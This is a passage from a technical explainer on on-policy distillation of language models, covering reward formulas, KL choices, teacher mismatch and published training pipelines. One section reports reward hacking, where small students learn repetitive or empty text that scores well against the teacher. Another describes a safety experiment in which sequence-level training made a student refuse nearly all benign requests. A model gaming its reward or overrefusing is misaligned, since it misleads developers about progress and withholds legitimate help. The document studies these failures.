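The log-ratio $r_t$ is not strictly an advantage, because an advantage averages zero over the policy's choices. The average of $r_t$ at a prefix is minus the reverse KL divergence, which is never positive. This offset doesn't change the average gradient, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't.

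In the algebra example, suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.55 to a minus at the sign, 0.40 to a plus and 0.05 to some other token, while the teacher assigns them 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The rewards would be +0.57, −3.00 and −1.61, and their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, would be −0.97. The reward from a single draw is a noisy estimate of that average, but the noise affects only that token rather than the whole response, as it would with a shared score.

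The reward also leaves out a token's effect on later rewards. A full treatment would credit each token with its own reward plus all later ones, because an early token affects which prefixes the student reaches. Thinking Machines sets the discount factor, the weight on future rewards, to zero. The company says a positive discount factor is more mathematically correct but found that it did not improve results.

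Even with a discount of zero, which trains each token only on its own reward, the teacher's probabilities partly reflect where a token is likely to lead. A capable teacher gives a sign error low probability, so the penalty falls on the token where the solution goes wrong, and the trainer needs no value function to trace the failure back to it. But the probabilities depend on how the teacher would continue, which may not suit a weaker student.

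### Comparing one token or many

The reward above uses only the token the student sampled. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the sampled-token version and describes it as the most common one. The full-vocabulary version calculates the exact divergence over every possible next token, which removes the sampling noise at each prefix. The top-k version is a compromise that covers only a small set of likely tokens, such as the student's 16 or 32 most probable ones.

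For a response of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the sampled-token version needs 10,000 of the teacher's probabilities, a top-32 version needs 320,000, and the full version needs 1.5 billion. A poor implementation of the top-k version can lose much of this reduction. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* describes an early implementation in the Miles training framework that pooled the candidate tokens from all positions and had the teacher score the whole pool at each position. The developers fixed this by requesting only each position's own candidates.

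Using the top-k tokens instead of only the sampled token does not always make much difference. *MOPD* (2026) compared the two versions on a 30-billion-parameter student whose teachers were copies of it trained further with reinforcement learning. The two versions scored within about two points of each other on every benchmark.

### From MiniLLM to Qwen3

Two papers from June 2023 introduced the method for language models. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used the same log-ratio reward with a policy gradient, but also credited each token with the rewards of later tokens in the response. Its students had 120 million to 7 billion parameters. In one test, GPT-4 scored responses relative to reference answers. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 76.4, compared with 73.6 for a student trained on the teacher's own text and 79.0 for the 13-billion-parameter teacher.

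Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, started from imitation learning in robotics, where a learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the actions it should have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. Applying this to text addresses exposure bias because the student gets corrections on its own prefixes. Their trainer treats the student's text as fixed and differentiates the divergence at each prefix directly. With reverse KL, this gives the same gradient, up to a scaling for length, that the sampled-token method with zero discount estimates from one token per position.

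The students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy training improved the initial student 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. Agarwal and colleagues also tried several divergences, and the best one depended on the task.

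Both groups started with students that had already trained on example answers, and later developers have kept this order. A policy gradient can only reinforce tokens that the student sometimes writes. Thinking Machines therefore treats ordinary fine-tuning as the way to make new behaviour possible, and on-policy distillation as a way to select the best of the behaviour the student can already produce.

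The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on models from the Chinese company Alibaba, applied the method to current reasoning models. Alibaba trained its largest models in four stages after pretraining. For six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, it replaced those stages with distillation. The smaller models first trained on text from larger ones and then wrote their own responses, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher.

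For the 8-billion-parameter model, Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on maths and programming prompts. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, a saved version of the model that had already trained on text from a larger one:

| | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
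| AIME 2025, % correct | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), % | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science), % | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Hours of GPU time | not given | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher on every benchmark with a tenth of the computation. The AIME scores average 64 attempts at each problem, so luck on individual attempts is unlikely to explain gaps of seven and ten points. The hours exclude the computation used to train the teacher, which had gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that copying a skill takes less computation than discovering it, which helps only a developer who already has a model with the skill.

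The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also argues that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widens the range of problems a student can solve. In its tests, distillation raised the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025. Reinforcement learning did not change either share. With 30 problems a year, each rise is one extra problem, which is too little to support the claim.

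### How much cheaper the method is

In October 2025, Thinking Machines published a replication with public models. It started from a model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using around 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that further fine-tuning on a teacher's answers would have needed many times as many prompts.

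The company estimates that the extra fine-tuning would take 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. It counts floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. On-policy distillation takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ of them, split almost equally between teacher and student. The extra fine-tuning would take the student 1.5 × 10²¹, nine times as many, if somebody has already published a suitable set of answers. If the teacher also had to write the answers, the total would be 4.9 × 10²¹, about thirty times as many.

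These figures are rough. The cost of fine-tuning is an extrapolation. The cost of distillation assumes a teacher with 32 billion parameters, but the run that reached 70% accuracy used a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, and would have cost less than stated.

The choice of teacher also changes what the replication demonstrates. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, was the same size as the student, and Alibaba had produced it by distillation from larger models. The student therefore received the larger models' knowledge indirectly, from a model that had already fitted it into 8 billion parameters.

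Another experiment at Thinking Machines compared learning a skill through reinforcement learning with copying it from a teacher. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation.

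A student trained on only one maths problem, which it answered 5,120 times over 20 steps, still came close to the teacher's AIME score. Since one problem can hardly teach much mathematics, the base model probably already had most of the knowledge, and thousands of responses graded token by token were probably enough to transfer the teacher's way of working through a problem.

### Restoring behaviour that later training damaged

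Another experiment from Thinking Machines comes closest to alignment, because its aim was to restore a trained behaviour rather than to teach a skill. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. It began with Qwen3-8B, which followed instructions well but could only guess at the documents' contents, and trained it on them. Knowledge improved, but instruction following got worse:

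| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in chat data limited the damage, but no proportion prevented it. Restricting training to a small set of added parameters did not prevent it either, and made the model learn less from the documents. The researchers then ran on-policy distillation on a public set of chat prompts unrelated to the documents. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, an earlier version of the student rather than a larger model. Instruction following rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%. Knowledge of the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%.

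This suggests a practical use for the method in alignment. A developer could keep a copy of a model that behaves acceptably, train the model on new material, and then use the copy to repair whatever the new training damaged, without needing the original training data or reward model. However, the evidence is modest. One model recovered four points on one benchmark, IF-eval, and no margin of error was reported. IF-eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions and does not cover honesty or the refusal of harmful requests. The repaired behaviour can also be no better than the copy's.

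LMSYS transferred a different habit, that of reasoning more briefly. It first used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in fewer words. This teacher scored 88.7% on problems held back from training and averaged 6,248 tokens per response. The student was the same model before that training, when it scored 84.6% and averaged 18,675 tokens.

The researchers set the reward for correct answers to zero, so that the teacher's probabilities were the only signal. The student's responses became much shorter after the first update, and most later batches averaged between 5,500 and 6,700 tokens. Its score rose to 89.5%. The student learned to write shorter responses from the teacher's token probabilities alone, without an explicit reward for brevity, but the two models were nearly identical to begin with.

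### Use in published training pipelines

Several developers of large models reported using on-policy distillation in 2026, mostly to merge specialised models into one. They do this because training a model for one skill tends to weaken its others.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters from the Chinese company Xiaomi. After ordinary fine-tuning, Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train separate teachers for areas such as programming, web search, mathematics and safety. A single student then learned from all of them, and the subject of each prompt determined which teacher's probabilities counted. With $\pi_{T(x)}$ for the teacher assigned to prompt $x$, the default advantage is

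$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{T(x)}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)} + \alpha\, \hat{A}_{\text{outcome}}$$

The second term is an ordinary advantage based on a score for the whole response, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The token-level term can show where a response went wrong, and the outcome term adds whether the response succeeded, which the teacher's probabilities don't measure.

On ten of twelve benchmarks, the student scored higher than the best teacher or less than a point below it. On AIME 2025, for example, its score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, while the mathematics teacher scored 93.9%. It scored 3.9 points below the best teacher on creative writing and 6.3 points below on a test of web research. None of the benchmarks measures safety, so they don't show how much of the safety teacher's behaviour the student picked up. That teacher had learned from another large language model,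 which scored its responses against written criteria. The student therefore received that model's judgements of whole responses through the teacher, as a reward for each token.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, applies the idea behind the company-documents experiment on a much larger scale. Z.ai trained the model in successive stages, each of which could weaken what it had learned in earlier ones. In the final stage, saved versions from the earlier stages served as teachers, and the log-ratio replaced the advantage in the usual training formula. Because this required no comparison between responses, Z.ai didn't need to sample a large group of them for each prompt.

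*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek merged separate experts for mathematics, programming, instruction following and software tool use into one model by minimising reverse KL. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared their probabilities with the student's over the full vocabulary. The survey also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as models that combine specialists in a similar way.

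Later reports differ mainly in the details. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters whose only reward came from twelve specialist teachers. Each prompt goes to only one teacher, so extra teachers do not add to the computation, though the developers still have to store and run them. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) uses four teachers and a forward KL over each teacher's 32 most likely tokens.

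*Beyond Passive Imitation* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method at an earlier stage of training, while adapting a model to mathematical text. Ordinary training on that text had made a 1.7-billion-parameter model worse at two mathematics benchmarks. With on-policy distillation, in which the student continued passages from the same text and a teacher scored the continuations, the model improved on both.

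In several of these pipelines, the teachers are other versions of the student with the same size and origin. *MOPD* reports that a stronger outside teacher gave worse results in mathematics and made training unstable, which may be why developers prefer related teachers. The small Qwen3 models are still the clearest case of larger models grading smaller ones in a published product. The method's widespread adoption is good evidence that it moves skills between closely related models, but weaker evidence that a much larger model can supervise a small one this way.

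### Is the reward "unhackable"?

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, which can happen when it trains on a reward model without a KL penalty. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL reward "unhackable", in the sense that a low divergence always corresponds to desirable behaviour, as judged by the teacher's probabilities.

There is a sound argument behind this. Add up the rewards over a response and average over everything the student might write, and the result is minus the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for whole responses:

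$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = -\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le 0$$

The total reaches its maximum of zero only if the student gives every response the same probability as the teacher. The student therefore can't score higher than a perfect copy of the teacher by producing strange text, as it could with an ordinary reward model.

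A low divergence means only that the teacher would be likely to write what the student writes, not that the text is true, safe or useful. A student that perfectly copies a flawed teacher still earns the maximum reward. The guarantee also applies only to a perfect copy, which a small student usually cannot become. For a student that falls short, some ways of lowering the divergence are much worse than others.

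Gu and colleagues had already observed this in 2023, when they trained a GPT-2 student of 125 million parameters with a teacher of 1.5 billion. Without special precautions, the divergence fell as intended, but the student quickly learned to produce repeated, short or meaningless strings that the teacher gave high probability. Language models often give a high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times, so the student can easily fall into repetition.

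Adding up the rewards favors short text because they are negative on average. If a student loses 0.05 points per token, a response of 100 tokens loses 5 points. If the student instead ends the response immediately, giving the end token a probability of 0.5 where the teacher gives it 0.01, it loses only 3.9 points. The empty response therefore gets a higher total reward.

The two precautions were to average later rewards instead of adding them up, and to sample each token from a mixture of 80% student and 20% teacher, which kept the text from degenerating. With both, the student scored 24.6 on the test set in ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. It scored 20.4 without the mixing and 14.7 without the averaging.

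Thinking Machines uses a discount of zero, which removes part of the incentive. A token earns nothing for leading to short or predictable text, because its reward depends only on its own probability. The weakness in the algebra example, where "8" received almost no penalty, remains. If a student starts repeating itself, the teacher also assigns a high probability to each further repetition, so the reward does little to discourage it. A falling divergence is therefore weak evidence that a student is improving, and trainers need to check it against something other than the teacher's probabilities, such as test scores or a reading of the student's responses.

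## When token-by-token grading misleads the student

A student can get worse while its divergence from the teacher keeps falling. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used five versions of on-policy distillation to train Qwen-3 and Phi-4 models only on competition problems the models had failed. Accuracy fell in all eight combinations tested, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The same training raised accuracy by 4.6 points when it did not concentrate on failures. Whether the method works therefore depends on choices the basic recipe leaves open, such as which later rewards count, which direction of KL to minimise and which teacher to use.

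### Crediting a token for later agreement

The basic method uses the token-level objective, which grades each token only on its own reward. The sequence-level objective also credits each token with the rewards of all later tokens. In theory, it is more faithful, because its average gradient equals the gradient of the divergence between the two models' complete responses.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, show that the sequence-level objective has a side effect, which they call future agreement bias. It favours tokens after which the student and the teacher agree about the rest of the response, even if the teacher would hardly ever write those tokens. Let $K(s,v)$ be the reverse KL divergence between the two models' continuations once token $v$ follows prefix $s$. The sequence-level update is then identical to a token-level update towards a distorted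 teacher:

$$\tilde{\pi}_T(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_T(v \mid s)\, e^{-K(s,v)}$$

Suppose the teacher starts its reply to a harmless question with a refusal 17.5% of the time and with an answer otherwise. A refusal is short and formulaic, so the models disagree little about how it continues, say by a total of 0.5. An answer is 300 tokens long, so a disagreement of less than 0.02 per token adds up to 5. With these invented values for $K$, the distorted teacher refuses 95% of the time.

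Strauss and colleagues found the same effect in a safety experiment. They used about 6,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, half of them harmful requests and half benign requests that can look harmful. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B, which refused 17.5% of the benign requests. Sequence-level training made the student refuse nearly all requests of both kinds. Token-level training moved both refusal rates towards the teacher's, so the student refused fewer benign requests and more harmful ones.

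Letting the models reason before replying only delayed the problem. In one response, the student reasoned that a question about removing computer viruses was safe to answer, but it still refused. The result also held for a Gemma student with 4 billion parameters and a Gemma teacher with 27 billion, which refused 12% of benign requests. Strauss and colleagues changed the prompt for this pair because, under the original, the student refused fewer benign requests than the teacher, so copying the teacher would by itself have raised the student's refusal rate.

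They also prove, for a toy task, that the effect can last a very long time. The student has to reach one leaf of a binary tree by turning left at each of $L$ forks. The teacher almost always turns left, but after a wrong first turn it chooses at random, as the untrained student does. The two models therefore assign the same probabilities to every choice after the wrong turn. After one sequence-level update, the student takes the wrong turn almost every time, and the number of updates it needs to recover grows exponentially with $L^2$. With token-level training, the number of updates needed grows only slightly faster than $L$.

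Both objectives have the same ideal solution, a perfect copy of the teacher, so the bias affects the path training takes toward it. In the safety experiment, four passes through the prompts were not enough to overcome the bias.

The bias helps when the short, predictable option is also a good one. Strauss and colleagues gave the Qwen models arithmetic problems that they could either work out themselves or pass to a calculator, and told them to prefer working them out. The teacher used the calculator in 7.2% of its responses. After sequence-level training, the student used it for nearly every problem, answered almost all of them correctly and scored higher than the teacher. Students with token-level training used it less and scored much lower. But a perfect copy of the teacher would rarely use the calculator, so this advantage is limited to an early stage of training and may depend on stopping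 in time. The developer also has to know beforehand that the short, predictable option is the right one.

Noise is another reason to grade tokens separately. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on the variance of the gradient estimate for a response of $T$ tokens. The limit grows with $T^2$ for the token-level objective and $T^4$ for the sequence-level one, so making a response ten times as long raises the first limit 100-fold and the second 10,000-fold. These are worst cases, but a small simulation also became noisier and less stable as later rewards gained weight. This supports Thinking Machines' choice to give later rewards no weight.

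Strauss and colleagues cite a proof that, on a simple two-step task, token-level grading can lead to a worse solution than the sequence-level objective if the student cannot copy the teacher exactly, and small students usually cannot.

### Why reverse KL is slow to teach unfamiliar tokens

The log-ratio reward minimises reverse KL, which averages over the student's own choices. A token that the student almost never chooses barely affects this average, even if the teacher strongly prefers it. The effect is visible in the gradient with respect to a token's logit, the raw number that a model computes for each token before converting the numbers into probabilities. At a given prefix, training pushes the logit of token $v$ in proportion to

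$$\text{reverse:}\quad \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(v \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{forward:}\quad \pi_T(v \mid s) - \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$$

The reverse KL push has the student's own probability as a factor, and the forward KL push does not. For a vocabulary of two tokens, with a teacher that gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the pushes on the right token are:

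| Student's probability for the right token | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 0.000001 | 0.90 | 0.00002 |

These are exact values over the whole vocabulary, so drawing more samples would not help. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, has the same weakness as reverse KL. Adding forward and reverse KL avoids this weakness because the forward term still pushes the student strongly.

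Strauss and colleagues prove that the time needed to teach the student an unlikely token with forward KL grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, where $p$ is the student's initial probability for that token. With reverse KL, the time grows at least as fast as a power of $1/p$, apart from a logarithmic factor. But the exponent shrinks as the vocabulary grows and is about 0.08 for 150,000 tokens, so the proof guarantees only a small difference for real models. The proof also assumes that training can adjust each logit directly.

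Their experiment is stronger evidence. They collected 96 programming interfaces, mostly new functions in Python libraries, that first appeared between October 2024 and April 1, 2025. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, dates from September 2024, so it could not have seen them. For each interface, a language model wrote five short programs (480 in all) that stop just before the interface's name. They trained the teacher, Qwen3-8B-Base, on the completed programs until it named the right interface 94% of the time.

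They then looked at the 93 programs for which the student had initially given the start of the right name a probability of at most 0.001. With forward KL, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, the student quickly learned to name the interface as often as the teacher. With reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon, it learned much more slowly. The student had trained on these same programs, so the test measures how fast it learns new names, not how well it uses them in other programs.

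Reverse KL is as good or better when the student can already do the task to some extent. Strauss and colleagues trained two small students on the MATH problems with four Qwen3 teachers and measured accuracy on 500 test problems:

| Student and divergence | 4B teacher | 8B teacher | 14B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, forward KL | 49.9 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 47.5 |
| 0.6B, reverse KL | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
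| 1.7B, forward KL | 66.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| 1.7B, reverse KL | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Before training, the students solved 13.0% and 23.3% of the problems. Forward KL gave worse results with larger teachers. It mostly raised the probability of tokens that the student had been unlikely to produce, which may have pushed the student into styles of reasoning that it could not carry through. Reverse KL mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely, but it did almost no better with the 32-billion-parameter teacher than with the 4-billion-parameter one.

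Reverse KL also makes a student's text less varied. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They counted the tokens with entropy above 1.0, roughly that of an even choice among three tokens. These made up 18.5% of tokens for the teacher, Qwen3-8B, but only 6.8% for a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter student. Where entropy is high, there are often several good ways to continue, and the student had dropped most of them.

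Jin and colleagues kept reverse KL everywhere and added forward KL, over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, wherever the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8. This applied to between 15% and 20% of tokens. They measured the gain over ordinary on-policy distillation on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Student | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | +1.16 | +1.37 |
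| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +0.99 | +2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.80 | +5.05 |

The larger gains in the last column are consistent with the students having kept more ways of approaching a problem. Randomness alone does not explain them. When Jin and colleagues rewarded the 1.7-billion-parameter student directly for high entropy, its overall entropy stayed about as high, but it scored lower on most measures and matched the teacher less closely at the uncertain points.

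### One token, several tokens or the whole vocabulary

The trainer also has to choose how many tokens to compare at each position. Scoring only the sampled token gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the reverse KL at that position. Comparing the full vocabulary gives the exact value but takes more compute. Comparing only the top k tokens reduces the noise but introduces bias, because it leaves out the rest.

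Fu and colleagues traced several failures to the sampled-token version. Most tokens get a negative reward because the student tends to write tokens that it gives a higher probability than the teacher does. The few positive rewards therefore have a large influence, and many go to filler words and short continuations that add little to the solution. Sampled-token scoring also penalised correct text that the two models tokenise differently.

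The remedy compares the two models' probabilities for the teacher's most likely tokens at each prefix. The trainer rescales each model's probabilities to add up to one within this set, and training collapsed without this step. The student also has to write with top-p sampling, which excludes its least likely tokens and so keeps it away from very odd prefixes. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 28.2% to 36.4% with sampled-token scoring and to 41.7% with the new method. The teacher, a model of the same size, scored 56.0%.

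Those averages exaggerate the difference, because they rest on one attempt per problem and most of the extra points come from a handful of AIME problems. Averaging 32 attempts at each problem of AIME 2024 gives a more reliable comparison:

| Method | AIME 2024, % correct |
|---|---|
| Sampled token | 20.4 |
| Sampled token, with top-p sampling | 21.6 |
| Teacher's top tokens | 17.7 |
| Teacher's top tokens, with top-p sampling | 23.6 |

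Comparing more tokens hurt results by itself but improved them by two points once the student's sampling was controlled. Small changes to the set of compared tokens can also matter. When Fu and colleagues trained one student alternately on mathematics and household tasks, adding the student's own token to the teacher's set cut the mathematics average from 41.7% to 26.9%, a drop they could not firmly explain.

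In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues found little reason to compare more than one token. They tested scoring a single sampled token against scoring the student's top 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens. The sampled token did about as well as the larger sets, and only the top-1 version was clearly worse. Top-1 scoring always uses the student's most probable token, and a small update can change which token that is, so the signal fluctuates. A sampled token varies too, but over many steps the samples cover all the likely tokens in proportion to their probability.

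Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, kept the single sampled token and changed the way it is scored. If the student gives the token it wrote a probability of $p_\theta$ and the teacher gives it $p_T$, the ordinary push on its logit is

$$(1-p_\theta)\,\log\frac{p_T}{p_\theta}$$

The first factor is nearly zero when the student is confident. In their main experiment, 72% of tokens had a student probability above 0.9, and together these tokens received about 2.4% of the gradient. The Bernoulli version treats each position as a yes-or-no question, this token or any other, and trains the student's probability of "yes" to match the teacher's. The push becomes simply $p_T - p_\theta$. Two invented tokens show the difference:

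| | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Ordinary push | Bernoulli push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident choice | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| Rare choice | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.45 | −0.08 |

Ordinary scoring concentrates on the rare token and almost ignores the overconfident one. The Bernoulli version does the reverse, and its push can never exceed 1 in size. Cao and colleagues compared it with ordinary scoring, with SuRe, which strengthens the updates on low-confidence tokens, and with PowerOPD, which replaces the log-ratio with a bounded quantity. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

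| Teacher and student | Ordinary | SuRe | PowerOPD | Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.38 | 44.95 | 47.67 | 51.76 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-RL, Qwen3-1.7B | 57.36 | 57.04 | 58.16 | 58.38 |
| R1-Distill-7B, R1-Distill-1.5B | 43.92 | 43.89 | 44.22 | 44.90 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, R1-Distill-1.5B | 48.05 | 46.95 | 47.90 | 50.13 |

The Bernoulli version scored highest every time, beating ordinary scoring by 1.0 to 7.4 points. Larger steps do not explain the 7.4-point lead, since a version rescaled to match the ordinary method's initial gradient reached 52.58. For every method, Cao and colleagues picked the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2024, which is also one of the five tests, so the absolute scores are probably a little high.

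### When a stronger teacher teaches worse

The last two rows of that table use the same student and scoring method but different teachers. The student, R1-Distill-1.5B, is a small reasoning model from DeepSeek that scored 43.88% before training. Ordinary distillation from the larger R1-Distill-7B left it at 43.92%. Distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is R1-Distill-7B after further reinforcement learning, raised it to 48.05%.

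Li and colleagues had already found the same pattern. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B, a version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning, as its teacher, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. R1-Distill-7B scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B on the same tests, but the student did not improve when R1-Distill-7B was the teacher. They conclude that a teacher must have learned something the student has not. Models trained on the same data by the same procedure give similar probabilities on the student's text, whatever their size.

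When Li and colleagues trained JustRL-1.5B with the larger R1-Distill-7B as its teacher, the student lost the gains it had made through reinforcement learning, even though the teacher's test scores were slightly better than its own. It ended at about the level it reached when its teacher was its own earlier version. A teacher's test scores are therefore a poor guide to how its token probabilities will affect a student.

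Looking for a better guide, Li and colleagues measured what share of the two models' 16 most likely tokens at each position overlapped. This overlap rose from about 72% to more than 91% during training with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, but stayed flat with R1-Distill-7B. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability, and training on them alone worked nearly as well as training on all of the student's top 16.

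Two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores also differed in how much their likely tokens initially overlapped with those of the student, the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The student learned more from the teacher with greater overlap, which had been trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, than from Alibaba's standard chat version. The overlaps became similar later in training, but the difference in accuracy remained.

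The evidence that overlap causes improvement is weaker. Cao and colleagues measured overlap over the top 20 tokens and found that their Bernoulli students improved the most, even though their overlap rose little or not at all. Rising overlap seems to be a sign that ordinary distillation is working rather than a requirement for every student to improve.

The unsuccessful teacher, R1-Distill-7B, could tell good responses from bad at least as well as the successful one, JustRL-1.5B. When Li and colleagues averaged each teacher's rewards over whole responses, a correct response outscored an incorrect one 75% of the time for R1-Distill-7B and 73% for JustRL-1.5B. They suspect that the larger model's rewards on individual tokens push in conflicting directions and partly cancel out, but they have not tested this. As with the Q-RM reward models, how well a teacher ranked whole responses did not predict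 how well it trained a student.

Two remedies made poorly matched teacher-student pairs work better. One is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's own text before on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues did this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 200,000 responses from the standard chat teacher, and the student ended up more accurate than one that went straight to on-policy distillation. Part of the gain may come from the extra training itself, which the comparison student did not receive.

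The other remedy is to use prompts that resemble the teacher's training data. Rewording the instruction around each problem to match the teacher's format was enough to raise accuracy. Reusing the problems the teacher had trained on also helped, but it made the student's choices much less varied, so Li and colleagues recommend mixing in other problems.

### Prefixes the teacher would never write

A well-matched teacher can still give poor grades late in a long response. The student's text has drifted away from anything the teacher would have produced, so the teacher's probabilities there are a less reliable guide to what a good solution needs. Li and colleagues measured the drift by cutting long student responses at various points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, and 2 points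 higher after 16,000.

The test used only responses of more than 16,000 tokens. The student had probably already gone wrong in many of these, so the decline may be less steep for ordinary responses. But training runs also suggest that long responses cause problems. Limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens per response produced the best students. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, accuracy levelled off or fell, and the overlap collapsed late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became erratic first at the end of its responses, then progressively closer to the beginning.

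This may be one reason training on failed problems did harm in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Failed solutions contain an early mistake more often than successful ones do, and the teacher then grades how plausibly the student continues from that mistake.

Limiting response length is the simplest remedy, and it works because on-policy distillation can learn from unfinished responses. It doesn't help with tasks that need long responses, such as extended reasoning or many rounds of software use.

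### Teachers that divide text differently

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and models from different developers usually have different tokenizers. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the student wrote the marker that opens a model's reasoning as three tokens, while the teacher would have split it at a different point. The teacher therefore gave the student's first token a low probability, and the student received a penalty for writing the correct text.

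Even models from one family can use different tokens to end a response. In Strauss and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen3 students were base models and the teachers were chat-trained, so their end tokens differed. Without a fix, the teacher would have given almost no probability to the student's end token, and every version of the training would have taught the student never to stop. They treated the two end tokens as the same. Fu and colleagues ignored the problematic special tokens when scoring. This raised their sampled-token average from 36.4% to 40.7%, although most of that gain came from five more correct answers on AIME 2024.

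Such patches do not help when the vocabularies differ throughout. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, align the two versions of a text instead. Their algorithm moves along both token sequences and closes a chunk as soon as the two sides spell out the same characters, which gives the smallest chunks that both models can score. If the student's log-probabilities for a chunk add up to $\mathcal{L}_S$ and the teacher's to $\mathcal{L}_T$, student token $i$ in the chunk receives

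$$\hat{A}_i = \Big(\frac{\mathcal{L}_T}{\mathcal{L}_S} - 1\Big)\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the student's own probability for it. Suppose the student writes a word as two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.8, and the teacher has a single token for it at −3.0. The ratio is 3, so the student's tokens receive −0.4 and −1.6. These add up to −2.0, the full difference between the models, and most of the penalty goes to the token of which the student was less sure. That division is an assumption, because the teacher's probability covers only the whole word. If the chunk contains one token on each side, the formula gives the ordinary log-ratio.

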